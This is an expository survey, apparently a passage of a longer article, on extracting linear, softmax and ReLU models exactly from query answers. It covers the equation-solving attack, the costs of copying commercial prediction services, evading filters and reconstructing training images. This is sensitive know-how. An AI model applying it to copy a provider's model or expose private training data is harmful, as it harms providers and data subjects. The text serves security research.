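# Exact extraction of linear and piecewise-linear models from input-output pairs

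## What it means to recover a model exactly

Model extraction means recovering a machine-learning model, or a copy that behaves like it, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its parameters. For some kinds of model, this is enough to work out the parameters exactly, because each output gives an equation in which they are the unknowns. For example, two points determine a straight line, and much of the subject is about how far this generalizes.

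A model is a function with parameters, f_θ(x). The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ stands for the weights and constants set by training. Most attacks assume that the architecture (the type of function, the number of layers and their sizes) is known. The target model is the one whose parameters are unknown, and a query is one input sent to it, together with the output it returns. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared recovering the parameters to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, reads their encrypted forms and tries to deduce the key. Neural network training aims at accuracy, and nothing in it makes a network resistant to this kind of attack, as a cipher has to be.

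Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave three motives for extracting a model. A customer who pays per query can copy the model and stop paying. Someone who wants to evade a spam or fraud filter can study a copy in private and look for inputs that the filter misses. A copy can also reveal information about the training data, because methods that reconstruct training examples, such as recognisable faces, work better when the parameters are known. Another motive comes from neuroscience, where researchers can record the output of some neurons and must infer the connections that lead to them. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, treat this as a related problem.

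### Kinds of answer and ways of asking

A classifier of handwritten digits computes ten raw scores, also called logits, one for each digit. The service that runs the classifier may return these scores, ten probabilities computed from them, or only the digit with the highest score. Returning only the digit is called label-only access ("hard-label" in the papers). A model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, does not convert its output into probabilities, so its prediction counts as a raw score.

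*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides the range more finely, into five levels: the label, the label with its probability, the k most likely labels with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and all the raw scores. Cryptographers now number these levels S1 to S5, as in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues).

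Converting raw scores to probabilities loses little information. With two classes, the usual conversion from a raw score s is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so anyone who knows p can recover s = ln(p/(1 − p)). With more classes, adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they determine only the differences between scores. Returning only a label discards nearly all the information. As Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation*, a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which for ten digits is about 3.3 bits per query. This limit on each answer does not determine how many queries a recovery needs.

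The other variable is when the questioner picks the inputs. The questioner can pick them all beforehand and submit a single batch, or pick each one after seeing the last answer, which is called adaptive querying. Suppose a label-only model takes one number between 0 and 1 and returns "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. Querying 0.5, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on, locates the threshold to within a thousandth after ten queries. A batch would need about a thousand evenly spaced inputs for the same precision. For a linear model that returns numbers, a batch does just as well because there is nothing to search for.

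### Linear functions, pieces and ReLU

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant: f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. (Mathematicians call this affine because of the constant b, known in machine learning as the bias.) A piecewise-linear function applies a separate linear model in each part of its input space. In the definition from *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026), finitely many polyhedra (regions with flat sides) cover the whole space, and on each one F(x) = Jx + b, where the matrix J and constant b belong to that region. Decision trees that return numbers are the special case in which every J is zero.

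The piecewise-linear models that matter most here are neural networks built from ReLU units. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which passes positive values and blocks negative ones. A single unit with one input is enough for an example:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 4) + 1

Below x = 2 the bracket is negative, so the unit is off and f(x) = 1. Above x = 2 the unit is on and f(x) = 6x − 11. The graph is a flat line that turns upward at x = 2, the function's one critical point, where the bracket is zero. Every ReLU network, however large, is piecewise-linear, because adding such units together or feeding their outputs into further layers of the same kind only produces more straight pieces.

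### Grades of success

The weakest result an extraction can achieve is task accuracy, which means that the copy's labels are correct about as often as the target model's. Because task accuracy is measured against the true labels, a copy can score higher than its target. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from some stated distribution, on which the copy and the target give the same label. Jagielski and colleagues, who set out this scale, observe that the two aims conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If a spam filter passes every spam message that mentions a conference, a faithful copy also passes them, while an accurate copy blocks them. Someone who plans to evade the filter needs the faithful copy, though a thief who wants free predictions may prefer the accurate one.

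A high-fidelity copy can still miss what a model does on rare inputs. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that return zero almost everywhere. If such a network has k relevant features that can each take p values, its output is nonzero on at most one input in p^k. For three pixels with 256 brightness levels each, that is one input in about 17 million. A copy that always returns zero would agree with the network on practically any random sample but miss its nonzero outputs. In the worst case, finding a nonzero output takes a number of queries proportional to p^k.

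Functional equivalence rules this out, because it means the same output on every input. In the usage of Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, the outputs that must match are the raw scores. Computers round their numbers, however, so a recovery in practice falls slightly short of perfect equality, and Carlini and colleagues introduced a version with room for error. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for x chosen at random from S,

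Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed it. A copy with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01 matches the target to within a millionth on at least 99% of S. The choice of S matters because a copy can match its target for pixel values between 0 and 1 but differ from it outside that range. The measure of error matters too. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) divides the error by f(x), so an absolute error of 0.001 becomes a relative error of one millionth for a score of 1,000 and one half for a score of 0.002. Values of ε for absolute and relative error are therefore not directly comparable.

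Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method checks full functional equivalence efficiently in every case. Researchers instead sample inputs, compute bounds on the error, or compare the recovered parameters with the true ones. Comparing parameters is also the test for the strongest grade, recovery of the parameters themselves, and it requires a careful definition of "the same parameters".

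### What no query can reveal

Take the unit from the example, double its incoming weight and its bias, and halve its outgoing weight:

f(x) = 1.5·max(0, 4x − 8) + 1

At x = 5 the original gives 3·6 + 1 = 19, and the new version gives 1.5·12 + 1 = 19. Below x = 2 both give 1. The two agree everywhere because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every positive c, and dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels the factor. Every query returns the same answer from both, so no method can tell from the answers which one is running. The answers do reveal where the bend is (x = 2), how much the slope changes there (6, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights), the level of the flat part (1), and on which side the unit is active. These three numbers and the side are all that the function determines about the formula's four parameters.

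The factor c must be positive. Reversing the signs of the incoming weight and the bias gives max(0, −2x + 4), a different function that bends at the same point but is active to the left of it.

Each hidden unit has its own scale factor, and the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. A network with 128 hidden units therefore has 128 independent ways to rescale its weights without changing its output, in addition to all the reorderings. Theoretical work such as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore aims to identify a class of parameter settings that differ only by reordering and positive rescaling. Reordering preserves the output for any activation function, but rescaling depends on the shape of ReLU and similar functions and fails for smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks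 via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026).

If a network has only these two freedoms, functional equivalence and parameter recovery amount to the same thing. Rolnick and Körding cite a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture has ReLU networks with no other freedoms, but they also show that networks with additional ones are more than isolated exceptions. For example, a unit in the second layer takes its inputs from ReLU units, so they are never negative. If the unit's weights and bias are all negative, it never switches on, and nobody can learn anything else about its weights. If they are all positive, it never switches off, and it acts as a linear step that can be merged into the next layer. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) aim only to recover the function in such cases. Their method reproduces the target's outputs as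 long as these units stay on or off, but it does not necessarily find the original weights.

Label-only access leaves even more of the model undetermined. Multiplying all the raw scores by one positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which is largest, so even the best possible copy matches the labels without determining the scores. High agreement on labels is also weak evidence that the copy has the right weights. In 40 runs on two small networks, the copies that Biswas and colleagues built gave the same label as the target on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 held-out inputs. When they stopped using the target's own weights to search for the units' signs, they recovered the signs less accurately, but agreement remained high. Their experiments also used information that a real attacker would lack, including gradients and hidden activations, so the percentages do not measure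 what an attack from labels alone would achieve.

### Solving and fitting

For a linear model with one feature, f(x) = wx + b, the query x = 0 returns b, x = 1 returns w + b, and subtracting the first from the second gives w. This is a closed-form solution because the number of equations is known in advance and arithmetic gives the answer directly. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against commercial prediction services.

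The other approach is fitting. It starts from arbitrary parameters, measures how far the copy's answers are from the target's on the queried inputs, adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap, and repeats. For a network with hidden layers, the process can stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists. The result also depends on chance. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing images on labels the classifier had supplied, varying the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. Copies that differed from the target in both respects agreed with it on 93.4% of test images. When both were identical to the target's, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor, agreement rose only to 93.7%. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was between 59% and 66%.

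That ceiling is specific to one dataset and one way of training. Tramèr and colleagues, with access to probabilities and about 54,000 queries on average, fitted networks with 20 hidden units that agreed with the target on every input they tested. Even so, this result shows fidelity only on the tested inputs, not the agreement on all inputs that a unique solution to a set of equations would establish.

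Input-output pairs from a ReLU network do not give linear equations in its unknowns. The unknowns multiply one another, as the incoming and outgoing weights did in the example, and the equation that applies depends on which units are on, which the attacker does not initially know. But the network is linear inside a single region, so the simple method works there. Attacks that aim at exact recovery therefore look for the boundaries between regions first.

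### Timeline, 1991 to 2026

The literature begins with Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) and its companion, Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990). Fefferman followed in 1994, Lowd and Meek in 2005, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Milli and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues, and Rolnick and Körding all wrote papers in 2019. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published on the subject at CRYPTO, a major cryptology conference, in 2020.

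Cryptographers have written much of the work since. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published at EUROCRYPT, Foerster and colleagues at NeurIPS, and Yi Chen and colleagues at ASIACRYPT. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published at EUROCRYPT in 2025. In 2026, Liu and colleagues presented *Navigating the Deep* at EUROCRYPT, and Ito and colleagues presented at CRYPTO. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues, appeared in August 2026. The papers by Abad and colleagues and by Liu, Ma and colleagues followed in September, and *Extraction meets Distillation* in October.

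## Linear models that return numbers: d + 1 queries and a linear system

Each query x to a linear model gives one equation, w·x + b = f(x), in the d + 1 unknowns w and b, where w·x means w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The quickest way to solve for the unknowns is to choose inputs that isolate them one at a time. The model returns b for the all-zero input. For the unit vector e_i, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, it returns w_i + b. Subtracting b gives w_i.

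Suppose a service prices houses at 3,000 per square metre of floor, minus 500 per year of age, plus 20,000. If it accepts any two numbers, even ones that describe no real house, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 20,000, 23,000 and 19,500. The first answer is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the coefficients, 3,000 and −500. Carlini and colleagues start their attack on neural networks from the same fact, that the slope of a linear function in the direction e_i is w_i.

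### Why d + 1 queries suffice and d do not

Zero and unit vectors are convenient but not essential. Write each queried input as a row (1, x₁, …, x_d) and stack the d + 1 rows into a square matrix A. The equations have exactly one solution when the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Geometrically, the queried points must not all lie in one hyperplane (a line for two features, a plane for three). Such points are called affinely independent. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) states the result in this form, with zero error and complete certainty. Tramèr and colleagues had required the inputs themselves to be linearly independent, which is impossible for d + 1 vectors with d entries. Adding a 1 to each row, as the coefficient of the constant b, makes linear independence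 possible.

An attacker with only d queries cannot determine the model. Any d points in d dimensions lie in some hyperplane v·x + c = 0. The model with weights w + v and bias b + c returns the same answers as the original at the queried points, because v·x + c is zero there, but different answers everywhere off the hyperplane. Choosing each query after seeing the previous answer does not help, since the attacker still ends up with d points.

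Random inputs also work, because if every feature can take any value in a range, the chance that d + 1 random points lie in one hyperplane is zero. An attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the training data, and the inputs need not be realistic, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out. This method is usually called the equation-solving attack. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines it as expressing extraction as a system of equations whose solution is the target's parameters or its training settings.

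### Probabilities and other invertible outputs

Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, applies the two-class conversion σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to a linear raw score, so its probability p gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b,

which is again a linear equation. Take a model with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and query it three times:

| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Unknowns |
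|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | w₂ + b |

Subtracting the first value from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

The same approach works for any output function that the attacker knows and can invert. A model that predicts counts, such as visits per day, often returns e^(w·x + b), and its logarithm is linear. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to decisions in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. If a bank approves a loan whenever g(w·x) reaches a threshold α, and g is monotonic and invertible, this is the same as approving whenever w·x reaches g⁻¹(α). Results about linear classifiers therefore also apply to logistic regression. They note that linear models remain common in banking and other regulated fields because regulators there value explanation and documentation.

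Explanations can reveal such a model's decision boundary in fewer queries than predictions do. The total of d + 1 assumes that each answer is a single number, but a counterfactual explanation is an entire input, the nearest point at which the decision would change. If "nearest" means straight-line distance, the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it and therefore parallel to w. In the example, the nearest point to (0, 0) with probability one half is (−0.2, 0.1). This displacement is parallel to (2, −1), and the boundary passes through its end. One answer therefore determines the label of every input, but not the probabilities, because w = (4, −2) and b = 1 would give the same boundary.

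Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough for any distance measure that is smooth away from zero. For measures with corners, their bound rises to d + 1. The sum of absolute changes is one such measure. Under it, the closest boundary point to (0, 0) is (−0.25, 0), which differs only in the first feature, so the counterfactual gives one point of the boundary but not its direction. Some services return robust counterfactuals, which lie a safe margin beyond the boundary so that a small change does not reverse the decision. Each robust counterfactual needs one ordinary label as well, so the totals double to two and 2(d + 1).

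### What has to hold

Exact answers at some inputs imply nothing about other inputs unless a known formula connects them. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a table of probabilities that need not follow any formula, so an exact answer settles its own entry and leaves the unobserved ones open. Extracting a linear model from d + 1 queries depends on knowing that the model is linear. If that assumption is wrong, the attacker can recover a wrong function that still fits every answer. For example, if the target is f(x) = x² and the attacker assumes a line, the queries 0 and 1 yield f(x) = x. A third query at x = 2 exposes the mistake, since it returns 4 instead of 2.

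Tramèr and colleagues turned this check into a general procedure that fits each candidate type of model to the same set of answers and keeps the one that correctly predicts some reserved answers. They also measured how much accuracy is lost when the assumed type is too general. For a target classifier with 530 parameters, the right type of model and 530 queries gave a copy that matched every tested label and whose probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁷. A general neural network with 1,000 hidden units, fitted to ten times as many queries, matched 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01.

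The attacker also has to know about any nonlinear step the service uses to turn an input into features. An unknown logarithm or square breaks the method because the outputs are no longer linear in the numbers the attacker sends. The attacker doesn't need to know about rescaling. If the service subtracts an average from each feature and divides by a range, the output is still linear in the original input, and the equations recover the combined model directly.

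Free choice of inputs matters because the attacker needs inputs that vary in every direction. An attacker who sees only predictions for real customers, all aged 40, cannot separate the effect of age from the constant b. A limit on the size of the inputs matters much less. Pixel values between 0 and 1, for instance, still allow d + 1 affinely independent points.

The d + 1 equations may not be linearly independent. If the attacker queries the example model at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the raw scores are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The third score is twice the second minus the first, so it adds no information. The system has three equations but rank 2, and every model with b = 0.5 and w₁ + w₂ = 1 solves it. Further queries on the same line would leave the rank at 2.

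The output function must be invertible at the queried points. For example, a rainfall model that never predicts less than zero might return max(0, w·x + b). An output of 12 gives the equation w·x + b = 12, but an output of 0 gives only the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0. The attacker can still solve for the parameters from d + 1 affinely independent inputs with positive outputs. A classifier that returns only labels gives only inequalities, so the attacker has to search for its decision boundary instead.

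Finally, the answers must be precise enough. Rounding them never makes the equations dependent, but it can change the solution by an amount that depends on the queries.

### Categories: the function without the parameters

Services usually one-hot encode categories. A colour that can be red, green or blue becomes three features, one of which is 1 and the others 0. Because the three always sum to one, different combinations of weights and b can produce the same outputs. Suppose the weights for red, green and blue are 1, 2 and 4, and b = 0. The weights 0, 1 and 3 with b = 1 produce the same outputs: 1 for red, 2 for green and 4 for blue. Subtracting any amount from b and adding it to every weight in a one-hot group leaves the model's outputs on valid inputs unchanged.

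This feature group has four unknowns but only three valid inputs, so the rank cannot exceed three. In general, if the encoding has g groups, valid inputs give at most d + 1 − g independent equations. For example, two categorical questions with three and four possible answers produce seven features and eight unknowns, but valid inputs give only six independent equations. Six well-chosen queries determine the output for all twelve combinations of answers, but no number of valid queries determines the eight parameters.

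This ambiguity doesn't affect an attacker who only wants predictions. It does matter to someone who reads the weights as an explanation, because the weight for red has no meaning by itself, though the difference between the weights for red and green does. An input that breaks the rule of exactly one colour can resolve the ambiguity. If the service accepts a blank colour and encodes it as three zeros, it returns b, and the remaining weights follow.

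### Nonlinear models with linear unknowns

The method requires the model to be linear in its parameters, but not in its input. For example, the parabola f(x) = ax² + cx + b has three unknown parameters, and each query gives a linear equation in them. Querying x = −1, 0 and 1 returns a − c + b, b and a + c + b, which determine all three. More generally, the model can have the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where the feature map φ(x) is a fixed list of known functions of x. The number of queries is then the number of entries in φ(x) plus one.

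A model with d inputs that includes all squares and pairwise products has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 unknowns, which is 6 for two inputs and 5,151 for a hundred. Adding cubic terms for a hundred inputs raises the number to 176,851. The equations stay linear, but each additional unknown requires another query.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses x, not φ(x), and that some values of φ(x) match no input, a complication missed in the 2016 paper. In the parabola, x = 1 and x² = 0 cannot both hold, so the attacker cannot query the unit vectors of the feature space. The attacker has to pick inputs whose feature vectors are linearly independent, such as x = −1, 0 and 1.

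Feature maps can help extract some support vector machines, which are classifiers and predictors that compare an input with stored training examples using a function called a kernel. A polynomial kernel corresponds to a finite feature map, and Tramèr and colleagues used this to reduce such a machine to a linear one. The popular radial-basis kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so the reduction does not work for it. Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, attacked a support vector model that locates people indoors while keeping their data encrypted. They extracted a highly accurate copy with 854 queries, which would have cost about $0.09 on Amazon's platform and taken seven minutes over the internet. Encryption hid the model and the data during the computation, but the attack needed only the results, which a customer has to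 be able to read.

Extracting a model takes fewer queries when its outputs share parameters. The model that Wu and colleagues fit to their tables has d variables, each +1 or −1. Given the other variables, the probability that variable j is +1 is σ(b_j + Σ w_jk x_k), where w_jk = w_kj. If a target has this form and returns exact probabilities, taking the logarithm of p/(1 − p) again gives linear equations. Recovering the first variable's parameters takes d queries. The second variable takes d − 1, because one of its weights is already known from the first, and so on down to one. The total for ten variables is 55 queries, compared with 100 for ten separate models.

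### More than two classes

A softmax model, the standard extension of logistic regression to c classes, computes a linear score s_i = w_i·x + b_i for each class and returns

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_c)).

Tramèr and colleagues observed that these equations are nonlinear and solved them numerically. But the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

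ln(p_i/p_j) = (w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j).

This is linear in the differences between the parameters of two classes. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) uses the same step to show why only the differences matter. One query gives c − 1 independent equations of this kind, one for each class other than the reference class, and d + 1 affinely independent queries determine all the differences.

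For example, suppose a model with one feature and three classes returns (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) at x = 0 and (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) at x = 1. The log-ratios of the first and third classes to the second are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 1 = 0 at x = 0, and ln 16 ≈ 2.77 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at x = 1. If the second class's weight and constant are set to zero, the first class has constant 0.69 and weight 2.08, and the third has constant 0 and weight 1.10. A copy with these parameters returns the same probabilities as the target for every x.

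The probabilities cannot reveal whether the target itself uses zeros there, because adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) contains a formal proof that no other change to the scores has this property. If the scores must average zero, each set of positive probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of scores, s_i = ln p_i minus the average of all the ln p_j. The answers thus determine (c − 1)(d + 1) combinations of the c(d + 1) parameters in a softmax model.

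A one-vs-rest model has the same parameters but combines them differently. It trains a separate logistic regression for each class ("red or not", "green or not") and then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one:

p_i = σ(s_i) / (σ(s_1) + … + σ(s_c)).

The sum cancels in a ratio here too, leaving σ(s_i)/σ(s_j) = (1 + e^(−s_j))/(1 + e^(−s_i)), but the logarithm of this ratio is not linear in the scores. The service does not return the sum, which changes with every input, so the attacker cannot multiply by it to recover each σ(s_i) and then apply the two-class method. In general the attacker has to solve a nonlinear system, although the model behaves approximately like softmax where all the scores are strongly negative, because σ(s) is then close to e^s. Each query supplies c − 1 independent probabilities and the model has c(d + 1) unknowns, so a rough minimum is c(d + 1)/(c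 − 1) queries. For five classes and 105 features, that is 133 queries, compared with 106 for softmax.

### The attacks of 2016

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on six two-class datasets with 2 to 112 features. They trained a logistic regression on each and extracted it with exactly d + 1 queries, an average of 41 and a maximum of 113. Every copy gave the same label as its target on all the test data and random inputs they tried, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's prices at the time, an extraction cost less than $0.10.

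The amount of training data does not affect the number of queries needed. The Adult dataset contains census records of 48,842 people, and the model that predicts their income has 108 features, so copying it takes 109 queries. A provider that trains models cheaply and hopes to recover the cost from prediction fees can therefore lose revenue from any customer who wants more than d + 1 predictions, because that customer can copy the model after d + 1 queries and stop paying.

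Their models with more than two classes needed numerical solving. The method adjusts the copy's parameters until its probabilities match the answers, and for softmax, with a small penalty on large weights, it has a single best solution and no false ones. Using as many queries as parameters, 260 on average and 650 at most, they again reproduced every tested label. The results for one dataset, a version of Adult with five classes and 105 features, show how the number of queries affects the result:

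| Target | Unknowns | Queries | Same label, test data | Same label, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
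| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

With log-ratios, 106 exact answers would have been enough to extract the softmax model. The 265 queries that left a quarter of a percent of random inputs wrong already contained more than twice the necessary information, so the remaining error probably came from the numerical method. The saving is larger for larger models. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model, a softmax over 10,304 pixels and 40 people, so that they could reconstruct the faces in its training set. The extraction took 41,216 queries and ten hours of computation. The model has 412,160 weights and no constants, so 10,304 independent queries with exact probabilities would determine it up to the shared shift. Even with 41,216 queries, their approach needed only about a twentieth as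 many as reconstructing all 40 faces directly from the service would have taken.

### Amazon's hidden features

The experiments on Amazon's prediction service tested the method where the attacker did not know the features in advance. Tramèr and colleagues trained the models in their own accounts and then attacked them through the public interface:

| Dataset | Encoding | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
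| Circles | bins | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Digits | none | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Iris | bins | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Adult | bins and one-hot | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

All four copies matched their targets on every tested input. The digits model, with ten classes and 64 pixels, has 650 parameters, and extracting it took one query per parameter. The other models needed an extra step because Amazon by default replaced each numeric feature with quantile bins. It sorted the training values, divided them into equal groups and recorded only which group each value fell into. An age of 37 might become "third bin out of ten", and the model learned a separate weight for each bin.

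The output of such a model stays constant while a value moves within its bin and jumps when the value crosses into the next. The researchers found the bin boundaries by changing one feature at a time and searching its range for jumps, locating each to within 0.001. If two neighbouring bins have the same weight, there is no jump between them, but the boundary then has no effect on the predictions. The boundaries also show how the training data were distributed.

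Bins are a form of one-hot encoding, so queries that specified every feature would have left the parameters undetermined. But when a query omitted a feature, Amazon's service set all of that feature's bins to zero. An attacker could therefore specify a single feature and get an equation whose only unknowns were one weight and the constant. The answers from the search for the bins also served as equations. Amazon had not documented its handling of missing values or its one-hot encoding, so the researchers confirmed their guesses about them by checking which ones led to a successful extraction.

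### Where the closed form ends

The network in the table of results has one hidden layer of 20 units, each of which applies a smooth function g to a linear combination of the inputs. A softmax layer turns their outputs into probabilities. Log-ratios still remove the softmax and leave a linear combination of the 20 values g(u_k·x + a_k). These values are like the output of a feature map whose weights u_k and a_k the attacker does not know. Because these weights are inside g and the outer weights multiply its output, the equations are not linear in all the unknowns, whatever queries the attacker chooses.

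Tramèr and colleagues resorted to fitting, which can get stuck in local minima. With 11,125 queries, five per unknown, their copy agreed with the target on about 99.9% of inputs.

A model's unknown parameters can also contain private data. Kernel logistic regression, a relative of the support vector machine, compares each input with stored training examples, which are among the model's parameters. For a classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits with 20 stored images, Tramèr and colleagues set up 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, of which 1,280 were the pixels of the stored images. The solution contained recognisable copies of those images. When the target stored all 1,257 training images and the attackers assumed only ten, they recovered something close to the average image of each digit.

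*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* describes an attack by Wang and Gong that can recover training settings from a model's weights. Training often minimises L(w) + λR(w), where L is the error on the training data, R penalises large weights and λ is a number the developer keeps secret. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0. Someone who has the weights and the training data can compute both ∇L(w) and ∇R(w), which leaves d equations for the single unknown λ.

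### Rounding and noise

Services return a limited number of digits, so the right-hand side of the linear system contains small errors. Their effect on the recovered parameters depends on the queries. Suppose each answer from f(x) = wx + b is off by at most ε. Queries at 0 and 1 give w as the difference of the two answers, with an error of at most 2ε. If the queries are at 0 and 0.01 instead, the difference has to be divided by 0.01, so the error can reach 200ε.

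The condition number of the matrix A measures this amplification. It is the largest factor by which a relative error in the answers can grow into a relative error in the parameters. It is about 2.6 for queries at 0 and 1, and about 200 for queries at 0 and 0.01. Affine independence makes the condition number finite, but a practical attack needs it to be small, so the inputs must spread out in every direction. Real data often don't, because features such as height and weight are correlated. An attacker who can choose inputs can avoid such correlations.

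Errors can add up in the copy's predictions even when the queries are well chosen. Querying the zero vector and the unit vectors gives weights that are each off by at most 2ε, however many features there are. But the copy's prediction for an input of a hundred ones can be off by as much as 199ε.

Converting probabilities back to raw scores also amplifies rounding error. The raw score is ln(p/(1 − p)), and its slope, 1/(p(1 − p)), is 4 at p = 0.5 but about 101 at p = 0.99. If a service rounds to two decimals, an answer of 0.50 means the raw score is between −0.02 and 0.02. An answer of 0.99 means it is between 4.18 and 5.29, and an answer of 1.00 gives no upper limit.

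Rounding the earlier example to two decimals turns its answers into 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The same calculation now gives w ≈ (1.95, −0.98) and b ≈ 0.49. Most of the error in w₁ comes from the answer 0.92, where the logit is steep. Querying (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0) returns 0.18 and gives w₁ ≈ 2.01. Spreading the points further apart would help with a plain linear model, but here (3, 0) returns 1.00, which has no finite logit. The copy from the original three queries still assigns almost the same labels as the target, since its boundary is x₂ = 1.99x₁ + 0.50 and the true one is x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5.

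Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding their softmax models' probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. One of the services, BigML, already rounded to five. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. These results are for numerical fitting. Log-ratios are more sensitive to rounding, because one probability that rounds to zero makes a ratio unusable. The effect on log-ratios depends on whether a service limits decimal places or significant digits. A probability of 0.0000012 rounds to zero at five decimals, but the 16 significant digits that Amazon returned preserve its logarithm almost perfectly.

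Extra queries reduce the effect of errors in the answers. With more than d + 1 equations, the attacker can find the parameters that best fit all of them, and errors at different inputs partly cancel. If the service adds fresh random noise to every answer, repeating one query n times and averaging shrinks the error by a factor of √n. Repeating a query doesn't reduce rounding error, because the rounded answer is the same each time. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* describes an attack by Yan and colleagues on a network that was defended by adding noise to answers near the decision boundary. They sent duplicate queries and estimated the true outputs from the differences between the answers.

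Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence a model, but it does not prevent this kind of extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private, but d + 1 queries still recover the weights. The researchers suggest protecting the parameters themselves in a similar way, but leave open how to do it.

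An attacker who can choose each query based on earlier answers can get around rounding almost entirely. Along the first feature of the example, the rounded answer switches from 0.62 to 0.63 where p = 0.625, and from 0.90 to 0.91 where p = 0.905. Bisection locates these switches at x₁ = 0.0054 and x₁ = 0.8770. The raw scores there are ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.5108 and ln(0.905/0.095) = 2.2541, and dividing their difference by the distance between the switches gives w₁ = 2.000. Every ten further queries per switch add about three decimal places of precision.

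## Finding boundaries by search: label-only classifiers and decision trees

When a linear classifier returns only "yes" or "no", each answer gives only an inequality in its parameters. An attacker can still get equations by finding points where the label changes. If one input returns "yes" and another "no", the straight line between them crosses the decision boundary, and bisection locates the crossing as precisely as the attacker likes. The raw score is zero at the crossing point p, which gives the equation w·p + b = 0.

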